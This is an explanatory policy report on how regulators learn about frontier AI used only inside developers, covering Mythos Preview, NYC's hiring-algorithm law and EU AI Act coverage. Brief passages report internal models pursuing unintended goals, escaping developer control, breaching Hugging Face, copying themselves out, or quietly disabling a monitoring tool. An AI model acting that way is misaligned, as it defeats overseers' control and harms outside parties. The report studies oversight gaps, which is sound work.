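# What regulators can and cannot learn about AI used only inside the firms that run it

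## What regulators need to know about AI used only inside firms

Internal deployment, or internal use, means making an AI system available for work only within the organisation that runs it, usually the one that built it. External deployment means making a system available to customers, partners or the public. A company that trains a language model and gives it to its own engineers has deployed it internally. If the company later sells access, it has deployed the model externally too. External deployment often comes weeks or months after internal deployment, and some models are never deployed externally.

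Many product rules take effect when a product reaches the market. In recent years the European Union, California and New York have passed laws that cover frontier models, meaning general-purpose models near the limit of current capability. The US state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Officials who enforce such laws can try a public chatbot like anyone else. They have no such access to a model that only its developer's staff can use, and they may not know it exists unless somebody tells them.

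### How internal use differs from release

An early long treatment of AI used only inside firms, *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), came from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It singles out three things that may change when a system stays inside: its safeguards, the access that people and other programs have to it, and the work it does. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses nearly the same definition of internal deployment, but excludes tools still under construction by counting a system only once it does useful work for the organisation.

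Safety tests on a developer's public model provide little information about the version used inside the firm, even where the underlying model is the same, because safeguards and access differ. Developers train their public models to refuse harmful requests, and add content filters and usage limits. Their own researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, because refusals get in the way of research. Customers reach a model through an interface that logs and meters each request, but employees may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other tools or let it call on other models. The model itself may also have permission to read the company's private code, change some of it and start new training runs.

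Internal systems also tend to do more important tasks. A company can give an internal system access to detailed records of user behaviour that no customer would ever see. Above all, AI developers use their models to build the next ones. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2025 workshop where an employee of a frontier developer said he had used internal tools to produce about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

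Stix and colleagues acknowledged that much of their account of internal AI use was conjecture, because in 2025 they found no public evidence of what permissions internal systems had. The evidence has improved since then, but most of it comes from the developers. Toner and colleagues wrote that outsiders' knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosure.

A model can pose risks even if no outsider can use it. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, the evaluation organisation METR described three: thieves may steal the model, staff may misuse it, and it may pursue goals that nobody intended while it has access to company systems. Tests just before public release come too late for any of these. Stix and colleagues went further, warning that developers could lose control of systems that automate AI research, or that a company could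 quietly gather enough power to threaten democratic institutions. Experts disagree widely about how likely such outcomes are, but the case for oversight does not depend on them, because theft and carelessness are ordinary risks. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) reports that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023, and that a US government staffer accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

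### Mythos Preview, February to April 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed dates for one model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to its *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, early signs during training worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour before letting staff use it widely. Anthropic wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's infrastructure. The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

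The public learned of the model by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a draft announcement was in an unsecured, searchable data store with close to 3,000 other unpublished files. Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that the model existed. On 7 April it published the system card and announced that it would give the model only to a limited set of partners, for defensive cybersecurity work.

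*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the period of internal availability before the announcement at "at least six weeks", counting from 24 February to 7 April. Anthropic told Nolan that "early access customers" were already testing the model before the announcement, so it was purely internal for thirty days at most. Some officials also knew more than the public did, because Anthropic had chosen to invite government organisations to test the model. The system card also describes a few problematic actions by early internal versions, which outsiders read about only after Anthropic had decided to publish.

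Six weeks is short compared with some earlier cases. Stix and colleagues noted that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. OpenAI also finished its Voice Engine system in late 2022 but made it public only in early 2024. Some of this delay is good because it leaves time for safety testing. Companies also have a commercial motive to delay. Delaney and Acharya argued that a company whose model speeds up research has little reason to sell that advantage to its rivals.

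### Coverage, compliance and the missing signals

Economists call it information asymmetry when one party to a deal knows something important that the other does not, as when only the seller of a used car knows that its gearbox is faulty. Regulators face this problem with every industry, and they have ways to reduce it. Kwon and Casper pointed out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors on site, and that drug companies must send the Food and Drug Administration their trial protocols before testing begins.

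The information asymmetry between firms and regulators affects two questions about internal AI: whether a law applies to a given system or use (coverage), and whether a covered firm has broken that law (compliance). Coverage may depend on how much computation went into training, how much the firm earns and where its staff use the model, while compliance may depend on whether the firm carried out a risk assessment properly or reported an accident in time. Mistakes about coverage are harder to notice, because a firm that wrongly decides it is outside the law files nothing, and the regulator can't distinguish its silence from that of a firm that really is outside.

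A regulator can learn a good deal about a released product without the developer's help. The launch shows that the product exists and who sells it. Users complain and post examples of failures. Outside researchers test the product's abilities and try to get around its safeguards. Rivals study it closely and have an incentive to point out its faults, and journalists follow up on all of this.

When a firm uses an AI system only internally, there is no public launch for outsiders to notice. The only users are employees, who depend on the firm for their jobs. Researchers and rivals can examine the system only if the firm gives them access, and reporters have to rely on tips and leaks.

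Kwon and Casper concluded that internal deployment generates none of these signals. That is a little too strong, as the Mythos leak shows. Executives sometimes disclose internal use, as when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code. An internal system can also harm outsiders who then raise the alarm. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models under internal test breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) linked the hacks in part to an unreleased model. Still, each of these signals depended on an accident or on the firm's choice to speak, so a regulator cannot plan its work around them.

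### The circle, and two further gaps

The lack of signals would matter less if a regulator could simply demand the facts. Kwon and Casper argued that often it cannot, because of the order in which enforcement works:

1. The regulator establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction.
2. It uses its powers over covered firms to compel disclosure.
3. It compares what it has learned with the firm's duties.
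4. It enforces the law against any breach.

The first step requires facts about the system's training computation, capabilities and uses, and about whether the firm has deployed it at all. Outsiders can supply some of these facts for a released product, but only the firm has them for an internal one. The regulator needs these facts to reach the second step, but only then gains the power to demand them.

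The argument applies to firms that are careless, read the law narrowly or have something to hide. A legal duty binds a covered firm even if no official knows about the firm, so a company that reads the law correctly and means to obey it will come forward unprompted. A legislature can also break the circle by requiring firms to declare themselves, or by letting a regulator question a firm before anyone has settled whether the law covers it. Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the asymmetry "is not inevitable".

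One of the two further gaps they found is unclear scope. Laws that assume a firm develops a product and then releases it tend to exempt research or define deployment as release, without saying how everyday internal work should be classified. For example, a company can label a model that writes code for its successor as research, even though the model is doing production work. Even a regulator with all the facts could then fail to establish that the law applies.

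The other gap comes from assessing a system only once. Staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to new tools or split it into variants whenever they like. Unlike a public model, it has no outside customers who need it to stay stable. Kwon and Casper imagined a system that a firm assesses in January and then adjusts daily through February. By March it may have quite different abilities, but the regulator's records would still describe the January version because no single change looked large enough to trigger a new assessment.

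These gaps persist partly because the line between developing, testing and using a system is blurred when a firm does all three at once with the same model. A research exemption narrow enough to prevent abuse would also burden harmless experiments.

Trade secrecy is the harder obstacle. Developers invest heavily in their models and in their methods of training and testing them, and anything they give a regulator might reach competitors through a leak, a security breach or a public-records law. METR, which wants more openness, conceded that keeping a model's existence secret gives it some protection from theft. Kwon and Casper replied that banking, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals have faced the same conflict and have found ways to let officials verify claims in confidence. That answers the objection in principle, but an AI regulator would still need secure facilities and expert staff, which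 take time and money to put in place.

Kwon and Casper also blamed competition. The first firm to automate its research gains an advantage that compounds, so firms have reason to deploy quickly and put off costly protections, such as cutting their networks off from the internet. This explains the poor security of internal systems better than it explains why the law doesn't make those systems visible to regulators, but it does suggest that firms will not close the gap by themselves.

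### An example firm

An invented developer makes the problem easier to follow from one law to the next. The firm trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the US state laws. Its annual revenue is $2 billion, all from products that do not contain the model. Its head office is in California, and it has teams in New York and Dublin. Staff use the model every day for coding and research, but the firm has never released it and has no plans to.

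An official who wants to know, without the firm's help, whether a frontier AI law applies can easily find the firm's head office, and job advertisements will probably reveal the teams in New York and Dublin. If the firm's shares trade publicly, the official can find its revenue in its accounts; if not, the official may have to rely on press estimates. If its revenue is 2 billion dollars, even a rough estimate would put the firm above the revenue threshold for heavier duties under the state laws.

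The official cannot work out the training computation from the size of the firm's cluster alone. Suppose she learns from a supplier that the firm rents a cluster of chips able to sustain 4 × 10^19 operations a second. The cluster would pass 10^26 operations after about 29 days and reach 3 × 10^26 after about 87. The law would not cover a model trained on it for three weeks, but would easily cover one trained for three months. The building would look the same from the street in either case. The firm might also have used the chips to train many small models or to serve its other customers.

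Developers are reluctant to disclose this number even for products on sale. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores companies on 100 indicators of openness, found that training computation was among the subjects they disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but the indicators also changed, so the two years are not strictly comparable.

The official also cannot tell that the model exists, what it can do, or whether the Dublin team uses it, which could matter under European law. So she cannot determine whether the rules apply. She also lacks the facts she would need to judge compliance, such as whether anyone assessed the model's risks, what permissions it has, and whether it has ever done something alarming. She can ask the firm, but if it answers, she will have no way to check what it tells her.

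### The tools

Lawmakers and researchers have proposed seven main tools for getting such facts to a regulator. The table draws partly on Kwon and Casper, who examined the weaknesses of most of these tools.

| Tool | What the regulator gets | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | The names of firms that consider themselves covered | Firms judging their own coverage correctly; a register of firms need not list their internal systems |
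| Periodic reports | A regular account of risks from internal use | The firm's candour, especially where the law asks only for summaries |
| Incident reports | Prompt notice that something went wrong | The firm recognising the event as reportable; normal operation stays out of sight |
| Record-keeping | A trail of changes, tests and incidents to examine later | Somebody having the right, and the skill, to read it |
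| Whistleblowing | Facts that the firm would rather withhold | An employee who sees the problem, knows that it matters legally and accepts the risk to a career |
| Compulsory demands | Detailed evidence, possibly including code and the model itself | Knowing which firm to ask and what to ask for |
| Inspection | A direct view of systems and records | A right of entry and expert staff |

Several of these tools are weak on their own. A demand for the example firm's training logs yields nothing if no rule made the firm keep them, and no official will send the demand until they learn about the firm from a register, a report or an employee. Officials who receive a periodic report have to take the firm's word for it unless an inspector can compare it with the logs behind it.

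## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: employers who judge their own coverage

New York City has regulated hiring software since 2023, and academics and state auditors have tried to find out how many employers obey. The software, which scores CVs or ranks applicants, is much simpler than a frontier model, and most employers rent it from a vendor. But they use it out of public view, so a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether a program scored her or how much the score counted.

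### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen job applicants or staff seeking promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website, and must tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

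The audit is simple arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of applicants the tool passes in each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, then divides it by the share for the most successful group. In the city's worked example, 170 of 390 Black applicants go forward (44%) and 412 of 797 white applicants do (52%), so the "impact ratio" for Black applicants is 0.84. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is a reason to investigate, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. It doesn't prohibit an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.5, although other discrimination laws still apply.

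Employers post the results on their own websites and file nothing with the city, which keeps no central collection of audits.

### The test that decides coverage

A scoring program falls under the law only if the employer uses it "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The department's rules define this as relying on the score alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including human judgment.

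Suppose two employers rent the same program. One gives the program's score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and the interview and work experience 30% each. The other gives the score 30%, and the interview and experience 35% each. The law covers the first employer but not the second, even if both reject exactly the same people. The weights exist only in the employers' internal procedures, and perhaps nobody has written them down.

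PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* reported that the original proposal would have covered most hiring tools. The department then narrowed the definition further while drafting its rules. Its September 2022 draft included employers that used a score to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, but the final text keeps only "overrule". So a recruiter who likes a candidate, sees a low score and moves him a few places down the list may now be outside the law. The department said it made the change for "greater focus". It widened the rules elsewhere by loosening its description of machine learning.

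### What researchers found on employers' websites

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues tried to count the employers that had complied with the law (*Null Compliance*, 2024). They had 155 Cornell University students look up 391 employers, chosen at random from a list of 511. Most employers on the list had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages, as a determined job seeker might, and recorded anything that resembled an audit or a notice. The researchers checked what the students found, and Consumer Reports emailed the employers to ask what the students had missed.

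The count came to 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time had published 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

These numbers could be off in either direction. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants, and the emails turned up two audit reports that the search had missed. But the researchers deliberately included employers with known audits, so the share among all the city's employers may well be lower.

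Wright and colleagues identified seven reasons why a search might find nothing, so they did not conclude that 5% of employers complied and the other 373 broke the law. The table compares each reason with the text of the law and rules.

| Why a search finds nothing | Is the employer breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool and has never heard of the law | Yes, if the tool is covered |
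| It uses a tool and has decided that the law doesn't cover it | Only if it decided wrongly |
| It accepts that it is covered and is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has had an audit done and keeps the results to itself | Yes, if it uses the tool |
| It sends its notices by email or post | No, but the audit summary must still be online |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules call for "clear and conspicuous" posting |

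An outsider sees the same thing in all seven cases. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", a term that describes what the public knows, not what the employer has done. They could not infer that any particular employer had broken the law. They also could not calculate what share of covered employers had complied, because nobody knows how many are covered, or estimate how biased the city's hiring tools are, because the only published results came from firms that had chosen to publish.

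Of the 26 employers that answered the emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the others said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs because of the law. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also found employers avoiding the tools altogether, even without enforcement. So some of the silence comes from employers that changed their behaviour because of the law.

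There are also signs that some employers hide bad results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, meaning they have an impact ratio below 0.8. Yet only nine of the 386 ratios in the published audits were that low. Some of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. One employer had taken its report down before the students began their search, and an archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

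Wright and colleagues argued that an employer's lawyers might well advise it not to publish its audit results. Publishing a bad impact ratio would give evidence to federal regulators and to rejected applicants who want to sue, while an employer that published nothing would risk only a city fine, which they calculated at no more than $547,500 a year. They thought a federal case could cost much more. The settlement they cited was for less, $365,000, but an employer would pay close to the city's maximum only if the city caught it and fined it for every day of the year.

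### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The department had relied mainly on complaints but received hardly any. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (RiskTemplate, 2026), a compliance guide, reports two. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports "very few" without giving a number.

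One reason may be that complaints got lost. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's public information line, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer it was about, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

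The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the data they used and the way employers posted the results. One company can account for several violations, and the Comptroller's auditors described them only as potential, so fewer than 17 companies may have broken the law. Still, the two reviews differ so much that the department probably missed a good deal. The department had a formal enforcement workbook and could call on the city's technology office for help, but DLA Piper reports that it used neither when deciding whether companies had complied.

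The choice of companies matters even more. Timko and Schmidt explain that all 32 came from lists, compiled at Cornell and by the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had published bias audits. The department therefore could not have found an employer that used a covered tool and published nothing. The Comptroller's staff searched more widely, using federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints to look for other firms that the law might cover.

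The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The first point is weak, because neither two complaints nor a review of firms that had published audits could have produced much such evidence. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up other ways of finding violations, or to investigate fully the possible violations the auditors had found.

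### The case for a narrow law and for waiting for complaints

A broad definition risks covering ordinary office software, much of which sorts and filters things. The law already has to exempt spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters by name. A broad definition could also cover scores that probably do less harm, such as one a recruiter only glances at before reading every application herself. Wright and colleagues acknowledged that a narrow definition may encourage employers to give software less weight, and that regulators in many fields let firms decide for themselves whether a rule applies.

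This definition is hard to enforce because it depends on the employer's private deliberations. Wright and colleagues proposed covering any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how the employer claims to use it. An official could then decide whether the law applies by finding out which product the employer rents, perhaps from the vendor. Some employers that barely look at the scores would have to pay for audits, but that seems reasonable in exchange for a test that someone other than the employer can apply.

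A rejected applicant rarely knows that a program scored her, so complaints are less useful for enforcing this law than for recovering unpaid wages, where a waiter knows what he was owed. The City of New York's guidance also asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which an employer that ignores the notice rule has withheld from them. The argument for relying on complaints is that a small agency can't inspect every employer in New York, and complaints direct its staff to people with a grievance.

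Sources disagree about whether the department could have done more. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively, but Timko and Schmidt report that proactive enforcement is allowed. Local Law 144 gives the city no right of inspection but doesn't limit it to acting on complaints, and the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The department would still have had to choose which employers to subpoena, the circular problem Kwon and Casper described.

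### Developments in 2026

The basic duties were the same when Cunningham and Witt described them in August 2026, but the department has changed. WilmerHale wrote in November that its new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former senior official at the Federal Trade Commission, had brought more aggressive enforcement and an early focus on subjects including algorithmic decisions. He also has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that his AI strategy stresses enforcing existing laws. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. Employers still make the first decision about whether they are exempt, but more staff and a willingness to use subpoenas could expose those that have decided wrongly.

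Some states have borrowed from the law, while others have taken different approaches. Cunningham and Witt describe a Connecticut law, due to take effect in October 2027, that covers a tool only if its output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision. Employers there will therefore also judge how much a score matters, and they will publish less because the law requires notices but no bias audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in employment decisions if it has a discriminatory effect. It also requires them to notify employees when they use AI in these decisions. Its definition of AI is broad, but the state has postponed the detailed rules on notices.

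### How far the lesson carries to frontier developers

Wright and colleagues expected null compliance wherever a law relies on transparency and lets firms decide whether it covers them. Frontier developers are easier to watch than New York's employers in one important respect, since there are few of them and most are well known. An official could write to all the obvious ones in an afternoon, and the example firm would be among them. The computation threshold in the US state laws also leaves a firm less room for interpretation than the word "substantially" does.

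The same difficulty arises with individual models. If the example firm reports nothing about its internal model, even an official who knows the firm well can't tell why, just as the city can't tell why an employer has published no audit. A register of developers, which New York State's frontier law introduces, would not change that. Complaints would help even less than they did in the city, because a hiring tool at least affects people outside the firm. Officials would also still need expertise, even with only a few firms to watch. The city's department had 32 companies' published audits to examine and still missed most of the problems that the state's auditors found.

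## The EU AI Act: does it cover a model that is never released?

The European Union's 2024 AI Act applies to developers anywhere in the world if they supply AI to the Union. It doesn't explicitly mention internal deployment, so its coverage of an unreleased model may depend on whether a company that gives the model to its own staff has "supplied" it. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) calls the Act's reach an open question and contrasts the Act with California's SB 53, which expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use.

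The Act regulates models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system is what people work with, such as a chat window or a coding tool with a model inside it. The duties aimed at frontier developers apply to models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws.

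Either of two events triggers the Act. A company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies it to the Union market "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. It puts a system into service when it first supplies the system to a user or "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Both definitions are in Article 3, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as it stood after the July 2026 amendments.

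### Four routes into the Act

*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal memorandum for Apollo Research, makes the most detailed case that the Act covers models that are never released. Pistillo found four possible grounds for coverage in Article 2(1), which sets the Act's scope.

The best argument that the Act covers an unreleased model relies on the words "own use". Article 2(1)(a) covers any provider that puts an AI system into service in the Union, wherever the provider is based. On a plain reading, a developer that builds a coding assistant and gives it to engineers in an EU office has supplied a system for its own use there. The Act's definition of an AI system does not distinguish between staff and customers. Pistillo acknowledged that the phrase "in the Union" is unclear. For example, an engineer in Dublin may be using a model that runs on servers in Iowa.

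Pistillo also argued that internal use could count as placing a system on the market, though he had doubts about this reading. EU product guidance describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and the EU's deforestation law extends a similar phrase to goods that a trader uses in its own business. But few people would say that a company put a product on the market by giving it to its own accountants. The reading would also leave little difference between the two legal events.

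The other two routes depend on where people use the system or its results. Article 2(1)(b) covers "deployers" in the Union, meaning organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, which could include a developer's Dublin office. Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign companies if somebody uses the system's output in the Union. For example, a developer might run an AI researcher entirely in California and send its findings to colleagues in Dublin, who work from them.

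These routes bring a system under the Act, but most internal systems then face few duties. The heavy duties for systems apply to "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and a coding assistant is not a high-risk use. A regulator can learn much about an internal frontier model under the Act only if the duties for models also apply.

### From the system to the model

Article 2(1)(a) makes it harder to argue that the Act covers a model that is never released. It covers providers that put *systems* into service, but for general-purpose *models* it mentions only placing on the market. A developer could therefore argue that it may use a model internally indefinitely without having to meet any of the duties for models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model supports this argument, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed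 on the market.

Pistillo's answer relies on Recital 97, one of the numbered explanations at the start of the Act. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff usually reach a model through a chat window, a code editor or a program that lets it run commands, and each of these is a system. So a developer that gave its Dublin engineers a coding assistant built on its own model would, by doing so, place that model on the market.

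He added that the opposite reading would have an odd result. The Act would cover a modest, specialised system that a company built for its staff but exempt the far more capable general-purpose model the same staff used.

Recitals help courts interpret an EU law, but they can't override its articles. Pistillo relied on that rule when he dismissed Recital 109, which seems to widen the research exemption. A developer could use the same rule against him, arguing that lawmakers chose the words "placing on the market" for models and meant them. The reasonable reply is that Recital 97 explains what those words mean without contradicting them.

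The recital also contains an exception, which Pistillo quoted only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a developer uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A model that summarises meetings would probably qualify, but one that writes most of the code in the company's products is harder to classify.

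The next sentence of Recital 97 seems to exclude the most powerful models from this exception. Those with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations under this Regulation". This is probably the best textual support for the view that the Act covers internal frontier models. A developer would reply that no obligation is "relevant" to a model until it reaches the market, which leaves open whether the Act covers a model that is never released.

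The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list examples of placing a model on the market, and Pistillo pointed out that one of them is a model "used for internal processes". So the Commission accepts that a model can be placed on the market without having any customers. But guidelines can't extend the Act, and this example probably covers no more than the exception in Recital 97.

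### The research exemptions

Even if the Act covers a model used only internally, its research exemption could exclude that model. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". AI developers routinely use their internal models for research, so a broad reading would exempt much of the internal use that matters.

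Pistillo read the exemption narrowly. It applies only if the developer built and used the model for science alone, and under Recital 25 any other system useful in research stays within the Act. The same recital mentions "product-oriented" research separately, which suggests that scientific research means something else. To distinguish the two, he turned to REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year and treats work on scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a small model trained to deceive so that researchers can study deception would be scientific, while a system that makes training runs more efficient would be product-oriented.

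The comparison with chemicals is the weakest part of his argument, as he partly conceded. Some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly enough to include technological development and privately funded work. Purpose is no easier to apply, because an AI system might discover a new way for models to learn, which the company publishes as science and then builds into its next product. But the model must be "developed" for the "sole" purpose of science, and a general-purpose model that also writes product code was not, however broadly a court defines science.

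Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. Pistillo thought this exemption ended on the first day of internal use. That follows only if he is right that internal use counts as putting a system into service for "own use", so Article 2(8) can't settle that dispute. If he is wrong, the exemption could last for the whole life of a model that nobody releases.

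No court had ruled on these questions by December 2026. The "own use" argument is strong for a finished tool that staff in the EU use every day. Extending it from the system to the model is more doubtful, because that relies on a recital that contains an exception. Nobody has tested where scientific research ends, or how much early training and experimentation falls under Article 2(8).

### What reaches the AI Office

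The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, gets most of its routine information through the *Code of Practice*. Developers can follow this voluntary document to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers that don't sign must comply in another way. For models with systemic risk, the Code provides for four kinds of document.

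| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Before the model reaches the market, and after each revision | The developer's general method for assessing and limiting severe risks |
| Model Report | When the developer places the model on the market | Detailed tests, risks and safeguards for that model |
| Updated Model Report | After a material change, and at least every six months for its most capable models on the market | New abilities, tools or uses, and a fresh assessment of the risks |
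| Serious-incident report | Within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm | What happened, and how the model was involved |

The Model Report can reveal a good deal about internal use. Pistillo noted that the report must describe how the developer has used the model, including any use in building or testing other models. It must also outline how the developer plans to improve the model over the next six months, and whether the developer will use other AI systems to do so. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk.

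The report is due when the model reaches the market. If a developer uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, the AI Office gets the report only after those months are over. If the developer never releases the model, and internal use does not count as placing it on the market, no report is due.

Pistillo warned against confusing that problem with the duties that apply before release. Once a model is covered, its developer should have assessed the risks throughout its life, including during development. Under the Code, a developer should go on developing or using a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. So a company that intends to release a model has to consider internal risks early, even though officials don't see its reasoning until later.

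Incident reports are more useful for internal systems, because the deadline runs from the incident and the duty lasts for the model's whole life. But the Act defines a serious incident narrowly, as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying itself out of the company's control. If an internal model quietly switched off a monitoring tool and did no further damage, the incident might not meet either definition.

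### Records and who may read them

Article 53 requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The documentation must include the amount of computation used in training, which an official could not work out from the example firm's cluster. For a model with systemic risk, it must also describe the developer's evaluations and adversarial tests. Under the Code, developers keep their records for ten years after the model reaches the market.

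Few people can read these records. Companies that build products on the model get a shorter version, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Officials must keep trade secrets confidential, which should make developers less reluctant to give them the full records.

The documentation describes the model and how the developer tested it, but does not record what the model does in use. The Act requires automatic logs only for high-risk systems. Once those rules take effect, companies will have to keep the logs for at least six months, and national market-surveillance authorities will be able to see them. A developer could therefore meet all the Act's duties for models without keeping a record of which files its internal coding assistant changed.

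### The AI Office's powers

The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until August 2026, as Tech Policy Press noted. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model, either itself or through independent experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The Commission can also fine a developer for ignoring a request or giving a misleading answer.

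Officials evaluating a model under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) could examine the version that staff use, not only a public chatbot. They may ask for the model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), its source code, the infrastructure it runs on and every level of access that employees have. They may also require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't see what they test.

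In urgent cases the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings. The regulation's example is keeping a model off the market, which would not help much if the developer had no plans to sell it.

These powers apply to providers of general-purpose models, and a company becomes one by placing such a model on the market. If a company had only ever used its models internally, the AI Office might have to establish that the Act applied before it could demand the facts, which is the circular problem Kwon and Casper described. In practice, the best-known developers all sell some model in Europe, so the AI Office can question them about their compliance. It could also ask whether their staff in the EU use an unreleased model, but it would have to think of asking, and a developer might refuse to answer, arguing that the Act doesn't cover that model.

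Staffing is another limit. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, and Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, advises them on testing.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers, wrote that the requests' title, "Simple request for information", was misleading, and that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that the Commission did not name the recipients. The Commission left out some developers because it was already in close contact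 with them.

### Access to Mythos

EU officials had no compulsory powers when they tried to examine Anthropic's Mythos models. Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos Preview. In June 2026, a US export order shut down some versions of the model. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ENISA was cut off, while some early testers, including Cisco, kept their access.

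By September, ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, along with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported five months of negotiations. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) put the delay at three months, probably because it counted from a different date.

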